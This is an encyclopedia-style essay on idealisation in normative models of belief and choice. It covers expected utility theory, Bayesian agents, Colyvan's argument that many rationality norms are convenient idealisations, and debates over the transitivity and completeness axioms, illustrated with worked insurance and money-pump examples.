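# Idealisation in normative models of rational agents

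## What normative models and idealisations are

A normative model is a simplified, usually mathematical, description of a reasoner or chooser. Philosophers, economists and statisticians use such models to draw conclusions about how people ought to believe, reason or choose. The best-known examples come from logic, epistemology (the study of knowledge and rational belief) and decision theory (the study of choice, especially under uncertainty). All of them contain assumptions that no living person satisfies. Some of these assumptions may be standards that people fall short of, while others may only make the mathematics easier, and philosophers disagree about which are which.

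### Insuring a bicycle

A cyclist is deciding whether to insure her bicycle against theft for a year. The premium is £45. If she buys the insurance, the insurer will replace the bicycle if a thief takes it, so she loses £45 either way. If she doesn't and a thief takes it, she must pay £600 for another and walk to work in the meantime. She considers the two together as bad as losing £1,000. She puts the chance of a theft at 5 per cent.

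Her *credence* that a thief will take the bicycle is her degree of belief that this will happen. The standard model represents it by a number from 0 to 1, here 0.05. The *utility* of an outcome is a number for how good or bad it is by her own standards. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

| | A thief takes it (0.05) | No theft (0.95) | Expected utility |
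|---|---|---|---|
| Insure | −45 | −45 | −45 |
| Do not insure | −1,000 | 0 | −50 |

The last figure is 0.05 × (−1,000) + 0.95 × 0. According to expected utility theory, the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty, she should take the option with the higher total, and so she should insure. The general formula, as Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, writes it, is

EU(Aᵢ) = Σⱼ p(Sⱼ) × u(Oᵢⱼ)

where Aᵢ is an act, the Sⱼ are the possible states of the world, and Oᵢⱼ is the outcome of that act in that state.

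A small change in her credence would reverse the advice. At a credence of 0.04, the expected utility of going without would be −40, and she should keep her money; the options tie at 0.045. The advice therefore depends on a credence precise to half a percentage point, and few people could say whether their confidence in a theft is closer to 4% or 5%.

The utilities have to be just as exact. Decision theorists usually define them through lotteries, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives an example with holidays. Someone likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. To measure Bangkok's utility, we find the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that she considers exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that lottery has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The end points are arbitrary, so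 with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4. Applied to the cyclist, this procedure means that she is indifferent between paying the premium and running a 4.5 per cent risk of an uninsured theft, but has a definite preference if the risk is 4.4 or 4.6 per cent.

The table also leaves out many possibilities. She could buy a better lock or keep the bicycle in the kitchen, a thief might take only the wheels, or the insurer might dispute the claim. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory made such tables standard, wanted the states to include everything that might be relevant to the agent, and called a problem this detailed a "grand-world" problem. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts already give more than a million columns. Real people solve "small-world" problems, which are coarser versions of the same choice. Thoma reports James Joyce's view that this is rational so far as a person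 is justified in believing that the large table would give the same answer. She suggests that using a small table may sometimes be sensible even when the answers would differ, if they are close enough and it saves the effort of deliberating.

The formula leaves out the resources an agent uses to compute. This also makes the agent very different from humans, who cannot check all their beliefs for consistency with one another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, this human limit has led some epistemologists to doubt that complete consistency is the right standard.

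### Models, targets and idealisations

The bicycle table is a *model*, a simplified system that someone studies in place of a real one in order to learn about the real one. The real system, here the cyclist facing her choice, is the *target*. Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, argues that much formal work on rational belief is modelling in the sense familiar from science, and begins with a fish pond. A modeller watches the fish for a few generations and writes down

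Nₜ₊₁ = 4Nₜ(1 − Nₜ)

where Nₜ is the number of fish in week t as a fraction of the most that the pond can hold. From then on the modeller works on the equation. It ignores anglers and differences in size between fish, and time moves in whole weeks. Some of its consequences would be absurd as forecasts: from a half-full pond it gives a full pond the next week and no fish at all the week after. Philosophers of science call a result of this sort, which comes from the model's simplifications, an artefact, and a competent modeller does not report it as news about the pond.

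An *idealisation* deliberately distorts or omits features of a model's target. *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions* (Mäki 2019) points out that being deliberate distinguishes it from an error, a lie or a hypothesis. A scientist drops a hypothesis found to be false, whereas a modeller knows from the start that an idealisation is false and keeps it for a purpose. Mäki's example is an economist who sets a country's imports and exports to zero. The economist may be claiming that foreign trade makes a negligible difference to the question, that the model applies only to nearly closed economies, that the mathematics would otherwise be unmanageable, or that a later version of the model will include trade. Any of these claims can be true even though no economy without foreign trade exists. The assumption that computing takes the cyclist no time or effort can be read in the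 same ways. Read as a claim that the time and effort are negligible, it is plausible for ten minutes spent on one policy, but much less so for someone comparing forty.

A *Galilean idealisation* distorts a feature that the target has. Physicists who study motion on a slope assume a plane without friction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of an ice rink, whose low friction the modeller sets to zero. An *Aristotelian idealisation* leaves a feature out. A classical model of the planets gives their positions over time and disregards all their other properties. Many models do both, and this one also distorts the planets' shape by treating them as perfect spheres. Roussos counts exact credences on a continuous scale as Galilean idealisations, because people have degrees of confidence, but less fine-grained ones. Decision theory's restriction to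 two attitudes, belief and desire, is Aristotelian, and it leaves the cyclist's habit of refusing whatever a salesman offers out of the table.

Philosophers disagree about whether an omission introduces a falsehood. Some hold that a description can leave out a feature and still be true as far as it goes. Others, including Nancy Cartwright, allow that such a description can be false, for instance when it neglects a factor that makes a causal difference. For models of choice, the answer seems to depend on what the model is used for. Leaving out the cyclist's habit does not distort a calculation of what she has reason to do, but it may lead to a false prediction of what she will do.

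Idealisation also differs from approximation, at least as the philosopher of physics John Norton uses the terms. The university lecture chapter *Idealisation* gives the example of a skydiver. If a physicist drops air resistance from the equation for the skydiver's speed, the result is an approximation, an inexact description of the same skydiver. If the physicist instead describes a skydiver falling through a vacuum, the shorter equation is exactly right, but it describes a different system. Rounding the cyclist's credence from 0.048 to 0.05 is likewise an approximation. Treating her as someone who has such a credence and reasons from it without effort is an idealisation, because it replaces her with a different agent. This is the *ideal agent*, the agent a normative model describes, who satisfies all the model's assumptions.

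How much such a substitution matters depends on what the model is for. Teller (2001) gives the standard illustration in *Twilight of the perfect model model*. Physicists model water as a continuous, incompressible medium to study flow and waves, but as a collection of separate particles in thermal motion to explain why a drop of ink spreads through it. The two models contradict each other if read as accounts of what water is. Yet each resembles water in the respects that matter for its own question, and someone who has both understands water better than someone who has only one. On this view, a model should be judged by whether it is adequate for its purpose.

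The same applies to models of belief. Suppose one person knows that a coin is fair, and another has a new coin of unknown bias. Both may have a credence of 0.5 in heads, and the expected utility formula needs no other information about their beliefs to evaluate a bet on a single toss. But the number 0.5 does not show how much evidence supports each belief. Roussos mentions Dempster-Shafer functions, a rival formalism that measures evidential support, as better suited to that purpose, though he allows that the limits of the standard model are open to argument. Its defenders can reply that the model represents the difference in evidence through how far each person's credence would move after ten tosses.

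### Two senses of "ideal"

The word "ideal" can refer to a simplification or to a standard of perfection. Physicists call a frictionless plane ideal without meaning that planes ought to have no friction, while a parent who describes the ideal school means a school as it ought to be. In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr draws the same distinction for theories of belief, between simplification and perfect rationality, and calls such theories "ideal" in both senses. The word can suggest perfection even in physics, where an ideal machine is a maximally efficient one, but *A Philosopher of Science Looks at Idealization in Political Theory* (2016) describes the basic operation as suppressing factors present in real systems.

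The two senses of "ideal" are easy to confuse in models of agents, because one assumption can be ideal in both. Assuming that a cyclist has exact credences makes calculation easier, but that is no evidence about whether she would reason better if she had them. This is the reason for distinguishing *descriptive idealisations*, false assumptions that a modeller makes for simplicity or tractability, from *normative idealisations*, which are false of many people but belong in the model because people ought to satisfy them.

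Roussos compares the ideal agent to a famous caricature of Churchill as a bulldog. The viewer is meant to attribute the dog's pugnacity to Churchill, but not its four legs. Similarly, a model can represent the cyclist as an ideal agent. The formulas do not specify which of the agent's properties to attribute to her, so the model's user needs some other way to tell.

### One formalism, several uses

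Four people could use the bicycle table in four different ways. The cyclist can use it to decide. A friend can use it afterwards to judge whether she decided rationally. An economist working for the insurer can use it to predict how many customers would leave if the premium rose to £55. Someone who saw her buy the policy can use it to interpret her. If the utilities are right and she maximises expected utility, her credence in a theft must be at least 0.045. Frank Ramsey used expected utility theory in this last way in the 1920s, to infer people's degrees of belief from their behaviour. The mathematics is the same in all four uses. Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, stress that a descriptive model can be put to normative use without any change in its formal structure.

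Philosophers disagree about what makes a model normative. Michael Titelbaum holds that a normative model fits normative facts, such as the fact that it is irrational to believe a contradiction. Roussos thinks that whether a model is normative depends on what its user is using it for. An architect's model, for example, first represents a planned building and then becomes the standard the builders follow, even though the model and the data behind it have not changed. Roussos's account suits decision theory better, because economists and philosophers freely borrow each other's formulas. On his account, a normative model is any model that someone uses to say how agents ought to believe, choose or reason.

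A model can work well for one use and badly for another. Thoma notes that expected utility theory could be a good standard for judging choices but a poor procedure for making them, if most people are bad at working out expected utilities and do better with simpler rules. A cyclist whose rule is to insure whatever she cannot afford to replace may reach the right decision without calculating expected utilities.

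Researchers sometimes use two models of the same person, one descriptive and one normative. Beck and Jahn describe a 2001 study by Bleichrodt and colleagues in which participants ranked treatments that would certainly give them some extra years of life against treatments that might either give them extra years or kill them at once. The researchers used these rankings to estimate a model of how each participant in fact chooses, based on cumulative prospect theory, which they took to be descriptively accurate. They then derived an expected utility model of the same participant to determine how she should have ranked the treatments. They gave the second model precedence over the first, but Beck and Jahn object that the researchers offer little explanation of what makes it normatively adequate.

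### The standard ideal agent

The ideal agent in most of this literature is a Bayesian, so called after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes. Her credences obey the axioms of probability, which Roussos quotes from the philosopher John Earman:

- p(A) ≥ 0
- p(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth
- p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) if A and B cannot both be true

Together the axioms require, for instance, that the cyclist's credences in a theft and in no theft add up to 1. The second axiom applies to every logical truth, however hard to prove, and is part of what philosophers call logical omniscience.

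When she learns something, the agent updates by *conditionalisation*. If E is all that she has learned, and her old credence in E was above zero, her new credence in any hypothesis H is her old credence in H given E:

p_new(H) = p_old(H and E) / p_old(E)

Suppose the cyclist had a credence of 0.2 that a gang of thieves was working in her street, and 0.03 that there was a gang and she would lose the bicycle. If she learns that there is a gang, she raises her credence in a theft from 0.05 to 0.03 / 0.2 = 0.15, and the expected utility of going without insurance falls from −50 to −150. If she learns that there is no gang, she lowers her credence to 0.02 / 0.8 = 0.025, the expected utility of going without insurance rises to −25, and she should not insure.

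Finally, the agent chooses by expected utility:

choose an act A for which Σⱼ p(Sⱼ) × u(A, Sⱼ) is at least as great as for any other available act

Here u(A, Sⱼ) is the utility of the outcome of A in state Sⱼ. The existence of such utilities depends on assumptions about the agent's preferences, including *completeness*, the assumption that, given any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.

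Carr adds infinitely precise credences and immediate updating to the usual list of requirements, and observes that no requirement on the list is accepted by everyone who works on ideal rationality. But those who reject a requirement never do so because humans would find it too hard to meet.

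## Colyvan's argument that many norms of rationality are idealisations

In *Idealisations in normative models*, the philosopher Mark Colyvan (2013) argued that many of the principles theorists present as norms of rationality are idealisations "invoked to make life easier", like the physicist's assumption that fluids are incompressible.

The paper appeared in a special issue of *Synthese* on formal epistemology and experimental philosophy, whose editors, Hartmann, Lisciandra and Machery (2013), held that philosophers need not choose between formal and experimental methods. Colyvan's argument suggests one way to combine them. Suppose psychologists find that most people violate some assumption of decision theory. If the assumption is a norm, most people are making a mistake, but if theorists adopted it for convenience, the model may instead be unsuitable for some of its uses.

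Philosophers had compared rationality with scientific idealisation before. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak argued that finite agents cannot live up to the idealisations in traditional theories of rationality. In *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality* (1994), Hooker applied a theory of idealisation in science to Cherniak's arguments.

### The argument in four steps

In outline, Colyvan's argument runs as follows:

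1. Logic, epistemology and decision theory are normative models, and they contain assumptions that are false of real agents.
2. Some of these assumptions express norms, but many only make the theory easier to use.
3. Assumptions of the convenient kind are much like the idealisations in scientific models.
4. Theorists should therefore justify them in the way that scientists justify idealisations.

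Few people would deny that the assumptions are false of real agents, but it is more controversial that these theories are models. A philosopher could instead read decision theory as a set of direct claims about how people ought to choose, each true or false. Roussos argues that this reading makes formal epistemology look much worse, because its practitioners would be stating many falsehoods with no clear method for separating the claims they mean seriously from the rest. Modellers have such methods because they routinely work with useful falsehoods. Roussos admits that treating the work as modelling has drawbacks. Normative conclusions are less direct when convenient falsehoods have helped to produce them, and each model serves only a limited range of purposes.

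The second step requires a way to tell norms from conveniences. Beck and Jahn, who take the distinction between normative and descriptive idealisations from Colyvan, propose a test. A normative idealisation is one that an agent has reason to satisfy whether or not it appears in a model. The reason must also bear on what she ought to do, since it might be nice to have preferences of a certain kind even if no one ought to have them. Of the four standard assumptions about preference, Beck and Jahn are confident that only transitivity passes. Someone could resist the second step by claiming that all four are norms. Beck and Jahn consider this too drastic a departure from the usual understanding of them, although they leave it to further research.

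Colyvan gives three examples of scientific idealisation for the comparison in the third step. The first is the incompressible fluid. Real water compresses by about half a per cent under a kilometre of sea. Engineers studying flow in pipes can usually ignore this, but anyone studying sound must account for it, because sound travels through water as small compressions. The second is the constant growth rate in population ecology. Ten rabbits whose numbers double every year become 10,240 after ten years, which a large island might support, but more than ten billion after thirty, which it could not. The third is ignoring the gravity of distant bodies. Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun, pulls on the Earth with less than a ten-billionth of the Sun's force.

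In all three cases the scientists know that the assumption is false, and they can explain why it does little harm and when it would do more. They don't need to argue that the assumption ought to be true, for example that water ought to be incompressible. Philosophers of science already treat some assumptions about agents in the same way. Mäki (2020) lists perfectly informed agents together with frictionless planes and ideal gases.

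The fourth step changes what a theorist has to show. A theorist who regards exact credences as a norm, for example, must argue that the cyclist from the insurance example ought to have one, whereas a theorist who regards them as an idealisation can check whether the advice depends on them. If the cyclist can say only that the chance of a theft is between 5 and 8 per cent, the expected utility of going without insurance lies between −50 and −80. Insurance costs 45, so she should buy it wherever in that range the chance lies, and using a single number in the table does no harm. If her range is 4 to 6 per cent, the advice depends on which number the theorist picks, so the idealisation is no longer harmless.

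According to Beck and Jahn, Colyvan thinks modellers can justify idealisations in normative models in much the same way as in descriptive ones. They agree with him that normative models typically mix normative and descriptive elements, but they find the mixture more puzzling than he does, because a modeller may already need to know the right advice to judge that a false assumption is harmless.

### Logic, epistemology and decision theory

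Colyvan holds that supposed norms in all three fields are "very often" idealisations, which allows for genuine norms in each.

In logic, a plausible norm is that nobody should believe a contradiction, but logicians who model belief usually assume much more. They represent a person's beliefs by a set of sentences that is closed under entailment, meaning it contains everything that follows from its members. If the cyclist believes that her bicycle is either in the kitchen or stolen, and that it is not in the kitchen, the set also contains the sentence that it is stolen. Most people would draw that conclusion, but the set also contains every theorem of the logic, including those that no one has ever proved. Roussos notes that real beliefs are not closed in this way. A logician who accepts Colyvan's thesis can keep the closed set because it is simple to work with, without claiming that the cyclist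 has a duty to believe all the theorems. The logician can similarly defend the classical assumption that every sentence, even a vague one such as "this lock is strong", is either true or false.

Epistemologists introduce a similar mixture when they represent credences by numbers. Roussos borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in which Yasho is more confident that Sonya is a political activist and an accountant than that she is an accountant. This looks like a mistake, since she cannot be both without being an accountant. Yasho violates a norm that Pettigrew calls "No Drop": if one proposition entails another, credence in the second should be at least as high as in the first. To state this as an inequality, c(A and B) ≤ c(B), Pettigrew represents Yasho's credences by real numbers. But Yasho's mistake does not depend on those numbers, since anyone can point it out by comparing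 his two levels of confidence without giving them exact values. Roussos accordingly denies that the completeness and continuity of credences are norms. Beck and Jahn cite Colyvan for the related suggestion that models of Bayesian updating combine both kinds of idealisation.

Decision theorists add assumptions about preference to those about credence. Economists use many of the same assumptions to predict behaviour, without needing to regard them as norms. Roussos sees no reason why philosophers should insist that all of them are norms. Krister Bykvist and Roussos (2025) have since extended the approach to moral philosophy in *A plea for modelling in ethics*. They argue that moral philosophers already build models without calling them that, and that they should build them more widely.

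### Four ways to justify an assumption

In a 1981 paper, the philosopher Alan Musgrave distinguished three ways to justify an idealisation. Roussos summarises them with the example of air resistance. A physicist who sets it to zero may believe that its effect is negligible, or may restrict the model to cases where it is. If the effect is never negligible but including it would make the problem too complex, the physicist may leave it out at first and hope to add it later. Musgrave calls this a heuristic idealisation.

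Roussos adds a fourth justification for idealising, which is that the target ought to be as the model describes it. Idealisations justified in this way are normative. The modeller may be convinced of the norm, or may only want to find out what follows from it and how it fits with other norms. Roussos puts this justification on a par with Musgrave's three because the same assumption can have any of the four, depending on who makes it and why.

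Transitivity is a good example. Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose a customer is choosing between three insurance policies. The excess is the part of any loss that she must pay herself.

| Policy | Premium | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| A | £40 | £100 |
| B | £45 | £50 |
| C | £50 | £0 |

She takes the cheaper policy unless the premiums differ by £5 or less, in which case she takes the one with the lower excess. She therefore prefers B to A and C to B. But A is £10 cheaper than C, so she prefers A to C, and her preferences form a cycle.

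An economist forecasting sales of insurance policy A might assume that customers' preferences are transitive because customers with circular preferences are rare. If they make up 2 per cent of the market, they can change A's share by at most two percentage points, whatever they buy. This is negligible if the insurer needs a forecast accurate to within five points. A survey that found circular preferences in a third of customers would undermine the assumption.

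The economist could instead consider only policies with the same excess. The customer chooses the cheapest of these, so her preferences are not circular. The forecast then applies to fewer products, and it would be a mistake to use it for A, B and C.

As a first step, the economist might assume transitivity to represent customers by utilities. No utilities fit the customer in the example, because they would have to satisfy u(B) > u(A), u(C) > u(B) and u(A) > u(C), and the first two inequalities imply u(C) > u(A), which contradicts the third. The economist can begin with customers whom utilities do fit and later write a model that includes this customer's rule. This justification depends on the promise of a better model, which some idealisations may not allow. Hooker distinguishes reversible idealisations, which simplify only in matters of quantity, from irreversible ones, which he calls degenerate.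 It is hard to see how a modeller could promise to undo a degenerate idealisation later.

A philosopher who assumes transitivity as a norm holds that the customer ought to change her preferences. One argument is that a dealer could charge her a small fee for each swap from A to B, B to C and C back to A, leaving her with her original policy and less money. This justification would stand even if a survey found circular preferences in every customer. The philosopher would have to give it up only if someone showed that such preferences can be reasonable.

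The four justifications need different evidence, so a modeller who confuses them can defend an assumption with the wrong kind of argument. Roussos accuses some economists of this. They want to describe how people choose, but defend transitivity by pointing out that it is a norm, which doesn't show that people actually have transitive preferences. He thinks these economists should say that the assumption is approximately true, and could then add that people's acceptance of the norm helps to explain why. Colyvan criticises the opposite confusion, in which theorists adopt an assumption because it is useful and then treat it as a requirement of rationality.

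The classification also shows a limit of Colyvan's argument. An assumption can have more than one justification, so its convenience is not evidence against its being a norm. Transitivity is convenient because utilities cannot represent preferences without it, but it also has the best claim of any assumption about preference to be a norm. To show that an assumption is merely an idealisation, a critic must also show that the arguments for it as a norm fail.

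### Whether normative models succeed a priori

One objection to Colyvan's comparison is that observation plays a different part in the two kinds of model. Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, gives reasons to think so, although he too believes that decision theory develops by removing idealisations, as physics does. His example from physics is Boyle's law, P₁V₁ = P₂V₂, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas at constant temperature. When physicists drop the assumption of constant temperature, they replace Boyle's law with the combined gas law, P₁V₁/T₁ = P₂V₂/T₂.

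Weirich starts with a model of choice in which an agent has unlimited powers of thought and knows exactly what each option would lead to. She should choose an option of maximum utility. A more general model drops the assumption of complete knowledge, and in it she should maximise expected utility instead. The first model is the special case in which one outcome of each option has probability 1.

But physicists test gas laws by measuring gases, whereas Weirich holds that we can know a priori, by reasoning without observation, whether a model's principles of rationality hold for agents with the powers it describes. He treats whether real people have those powers as a separate, empirical question. A model built to put forward such principles succeeds if more fundamental principles of rationality support them. If that is right, facts about real people seem irrelevant to the model's success, and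 a theorist need not justify its idealisations as a physicist would.

The best reply uses Weirich's own distinction. Reasoning establishes the conditional claim that an agent with these powers, in this situation, ought to maximise expected utility. The cyclist lacks these powers, so a conclusion about her also requires the claim that her differences from the ideal agent do not matter in her case, and that claim needs a justification of Musgrave's kind.

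Weirich thinks that a real person who fails to maximise utility is irrational unless she has a good excuse, and that real people often have one. For instance, the decision may not be important enough to justify the effort of finding the best option. The cyclist's two options differ in expected utility by the equivalent of £5, so if she tossed a coin instead of taking the better option, she would lose the equivalent of £2.50 on average. If working out which option is better would take an hour that she values at £10, she has an excuse for not doing it. The idealisations remove such excuses, because an ideal agent calculates instantly and without effort. Whether the verdict on the ideal agent carries over to the cyclist therefore depends on whether the calculation is worth her time and effort, which no one can find out a priori.

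Weirich also goes some way towards removing the idealisation of unlimited thought. In its original form the model has the agent evaluate the whole possible world that each option would bring about. He proposes a model for agents who can process only a limited number of considerations without effort. They evaluate only an option's consequences, by which he means events that would occur if they took the option and that they could prevent by taking another. Under his assumptions, the value of the whole world is the sum of two parts:

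value of the option's world = value of its consequences + value of everything else in that world

The second part is the same for every option, so leaving it out cannot change their order. If everything in the cyclist's life that is unaffected by the insurance is worth 10,000, she can compare −45 with −50 instead of 9,955 with 9,950. Weirich observes that such an easy method raises the standard for real agents because it removes an excuse. His new model still assumes that finding the relevant considerations takes no time or effort, which is often untrue of people choosing insurance.

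Scientific models also have an a priori part. The fish-pond equation mathematically implies that a half-full pond will be empty in two weeks, and counting fish could not refute that implication. Counting becomes relevant when someone applies the equation to a real pond. Likewise, empirical facts become relevant to an expected utility model when someone applies it to a real cyclist.

Weirich is right that physicists would have a reason to revise a gas law if gases departed from it under the conditions it covers, whereas decision theorists have no such reason to revise their principles when people fail to maximise expected utility. Colyvan's comparison therefore applies only to the idealisations of normative models, not to their principles, but his argument needs no more than that. Even the principles face a kind of test, since, according to Roussos, philosophers fit their models to considered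 judgements about what is rational. They may reject an odd judgement as an outlier, much as scientists clean their data. Weirich could accept this, because judging what is rational in a case is different from observing how people behave in it.

### Unattainable standards

A defender of the traditional norms can also object that a standard is still a standard even if nobody meets it. Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* carefully defends this view. Carr holds that the norms for perfectly rational believers apply to actual people, who fail to satisfy them, and that these norms are not rough versions of a more lenient set of true norms.

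Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", and people cannot satisfy these norms. Carr replies that what someone can do depends on which facts the speaker holds fixed. Suppose Kerry's library books are due at six o'clock. She ought to return them by six. But it is now 5:40 and she is an hour away. Given those facts, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both "ought" statements are true. The second holds more facts fixed, which leaves Kerry fewer options and lowers the standard, but both rank her options the same way. Carr suggests that ideal and non-ideal epistemologists likewise share one ranking of states of belief. Non-ideal epistemologists hold some human limits fixed, such as limited memory and computing power, while ideal epistemologists do not.

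A belief can be irrational even if the person cannot help holding it. People with somatoparaphrenia have the delusion that one of their limbs belongs to someone else, and they invent elaborate explanations when shown proof that it is theirs. In a sense they cannot believe otherwise, but we still consider the belief irrational.

Colyvan can accept all this, because his complaint is that theorists adopted many of the norms for convenience, not that the norms are hard to satisfy. No one can avoid every mistake in arithmetic, but avoiding them all is still a reasonable standard. Conversely, an economist may assume for simplicity that people care only about their own money. Some people could probably do that, but it does not follow that they ought to.

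On Carr's account, an assumption is a genuine norm only if satisfying it puts a believer higher in the ranking, and a defender has to show this for each assumption separately. This is easy to show for avoiding contradictions but much harder for infinitely precise credences. If the cyclist's only evidence is that thieves took about one bicycle in twenty from her street last year, it is difficult to say why a credence of exactly 0.0523871 would make her more rational than the opinion that the chance is around 5 per cent.

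Defenders sometimes appeal to theorems here, but a theorem can show that an assumption is a norm only if its own premises are norms. Cox's theorem, for example, derives the rules of probability from conditions on degrees of plausibility, and one of its premises is that a single real number can represent each degree. Someone who doubts that rational people must have exact credences will doubt that premise too. The defence of unattainable standards therefore works for any assumption that there is independent reason to accept as a norm, but it does not provide that reason. Whether Colyvan is right to say "very often" depends on how many of the assumptions have such independent support.

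## Which assumptions of expected utility theory are norms

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. Colyvan's claim is easiest to test on these axioms because theorists have stated them exactly and debated each for decades. Beck and Jahn are confident only that transitivity is a norm. They leave independence undecided and regard completeness and continuity as descriptive idealisations in most uses of the theory. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends all four as requirements of rationality.

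### The axioms and what each contributes

The axioms concern prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a final outcome is a description of everything the agent cares about. X ≻ Y means that she prefers X to Y, X ∼ Y that she is indifferent, and X ≿ Y that she either prefers X or is indifferent. XpY is a lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. In Gustafsson's formulation, the axioms are:

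- Completeness: X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ, for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ.

If the axioms hold for prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, there is a real-valued function u such that

X ≿ Y if and only if Σ u(o) × p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) × p_Y(o)

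where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in prospect X. Any other function that does this differs from u only in its zero point and unit, as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit.

The opening holiday example shows how the axioms work together. Cardiff is the best destination and Amsterdam the worst. Completeness and transitivity put all prospects in one ranking, possibly with ties. Continuity, together with the other axioms, ensures that some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam ties with Bangkok. The chance of Cardiff in that lottery is 3/4, which is Bangkok's utility. Independence then lets us substitute the lottery for Bangkok inside any larger prospect. Suppose a travel agent offers an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. After the substitution, the offer is a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam, and its expected utility is also 3/8. We can reduce any prospect to a single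 chance of Cardiff in the same way, and the traveller prefers whichever prospect has the higher chance.

### Transitivity

A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what she could have kept for free. Gustafsson retells an example from 1955, in which a dean has three contracts for a new professor.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
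| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money. The dean can therefore exploit her as the dealer could exploit the insurance customer. If he charges $20 for each swap, from A to C, C to B and B back to A, she ends up with her original contract and $60 less.

If she knows the dean's plan in advance, she can avoid this. She foresees that once she holds B she will pay to return to A, so she would rather stop at C. Gustafsson therefore proposes a different series of offers, which works on people with foresight. The dean first asks for $20 to leave her alone with A. If she refuses, he will offer B in exchange for A, and if she refuses that too, he will offer C in exchange for A. She would accept the last offer, because she prefers C to A. Refusing the second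 offer therefore leads to C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B, and she would rather have A with $20 less. She pays the $20, though she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

The professor knows everything the dean knows and still loses by her own standards, which is good evidence that circular preferences are irrational. But the transitivity axiom also covers indifference, where the case for it is much weaker.

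In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) objected that people cannot discriminate perfectly between utilities. He imagined someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. We prepare 401 cups with from one cube up to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the last. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last.

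Luce proposed to model such preferences by semiorders. In a semiorder, a person prefers one option only if its utility is higher by more than some threshold δ:

X ≻ Y if and only if u(X) > u(Y) + δ

Suppose the utility of a cup is minus the number of cubes in it, and δ is 0.25. She is then indifferent between 1 cube and 1.2, and between 1.2 and 1.4, but prefers 1 to 1.4. Strict preference remains transitive, because if X exceeds Y by more than δ and Y exceeds Z by more than δ, then X exceeds Z by more than 2δ. For a finite set of options, preferences have this form if nobody prefers an option to itself and two further conditions hold:

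- if W ≻ X and Y ≻ Z, then W ≻ Z or Y ≻ X
- if W ≻ X and X ≻ Y, then for any Z, W ≻ Z or Z ≻ Y

In psychology, the just-noticeable difference (jnd) is the smallest difference that someone can detect. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes the usual assumption of transitivity as "a mathematical idealization that sets the jnd to zero". Removing this idealisation can make a model more informative, because positive thresholds make the utility function almost unique and provide a unit for comparing utilities between people.

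Gustafsson has two arguments against preferences like the coffee drinker's. One assumes that if someone is indifferent between two options, making one of them slightly worse will always lead her to prefer the other. He admits that this is itself a special case of transitivity. A traveller might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if the trip to Boston costs a dollar.

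The other argument uses gambles. Suppose the drinker cares only about taste and prefers three lumps to one, but cannot distinguish either from two. One of three events will happen, and each gamble gives her a different cup in each event.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Gamble 2 | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Gamble 3 | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

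Gustafsson assumes that the agent should prefer a gamble that is at least as good as another in every event and better in one. Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 in event 1, and she is indifferent between them in the other events, so she should prefer gamble 1. By the same reasoning, she should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1. Her preferences form a cycle, which the dean can exploit.

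The drinker can reasonably reply that if the events are equally likely, all three gambles give her the same one-in-three chance of each cup, so she should be indifferent between them. Gustafsson's principle requires her to prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 because it treats differences too small to taste as zero. In events 2 and 3 these differences favour gamble 2, and together they can cancel out its disadvantage in event 1. Someone with thresholds therefore has good reason to reject the principle.

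Beck and Jahn call transitivity a norm, but they state it only for strict preference, and Luce's drinker satisfies that version. The theorem needs a stronger version that also covers indifference. The evidence supports calling the weaker version a norm and the extension to indifference an idealisation, which is usually harmless when the differences at stake are well above the threshold.

### Completeness

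Suppose a graduate must choose between training as a doctor, which will pay £50,000 a year, and joining an orchestra for £30,000. After weeks of thought, she prefers neither. We can test whether she is indifferent by raising the doctor's salary by £500. If she were indifferent, she would now prefer medicine, because she would rather be a doctor on £50,500 than on £50,000. If she still has no preference between medicine and the orchestra, she was not indifferent in the sense that the theory requires. Gustafsson calls her attitude a preferential gap. No assignment of utilities to the three options fits her preferences, because the two original careers would need equal utilities, and the better-paid medical career would then have a higher utility than both.

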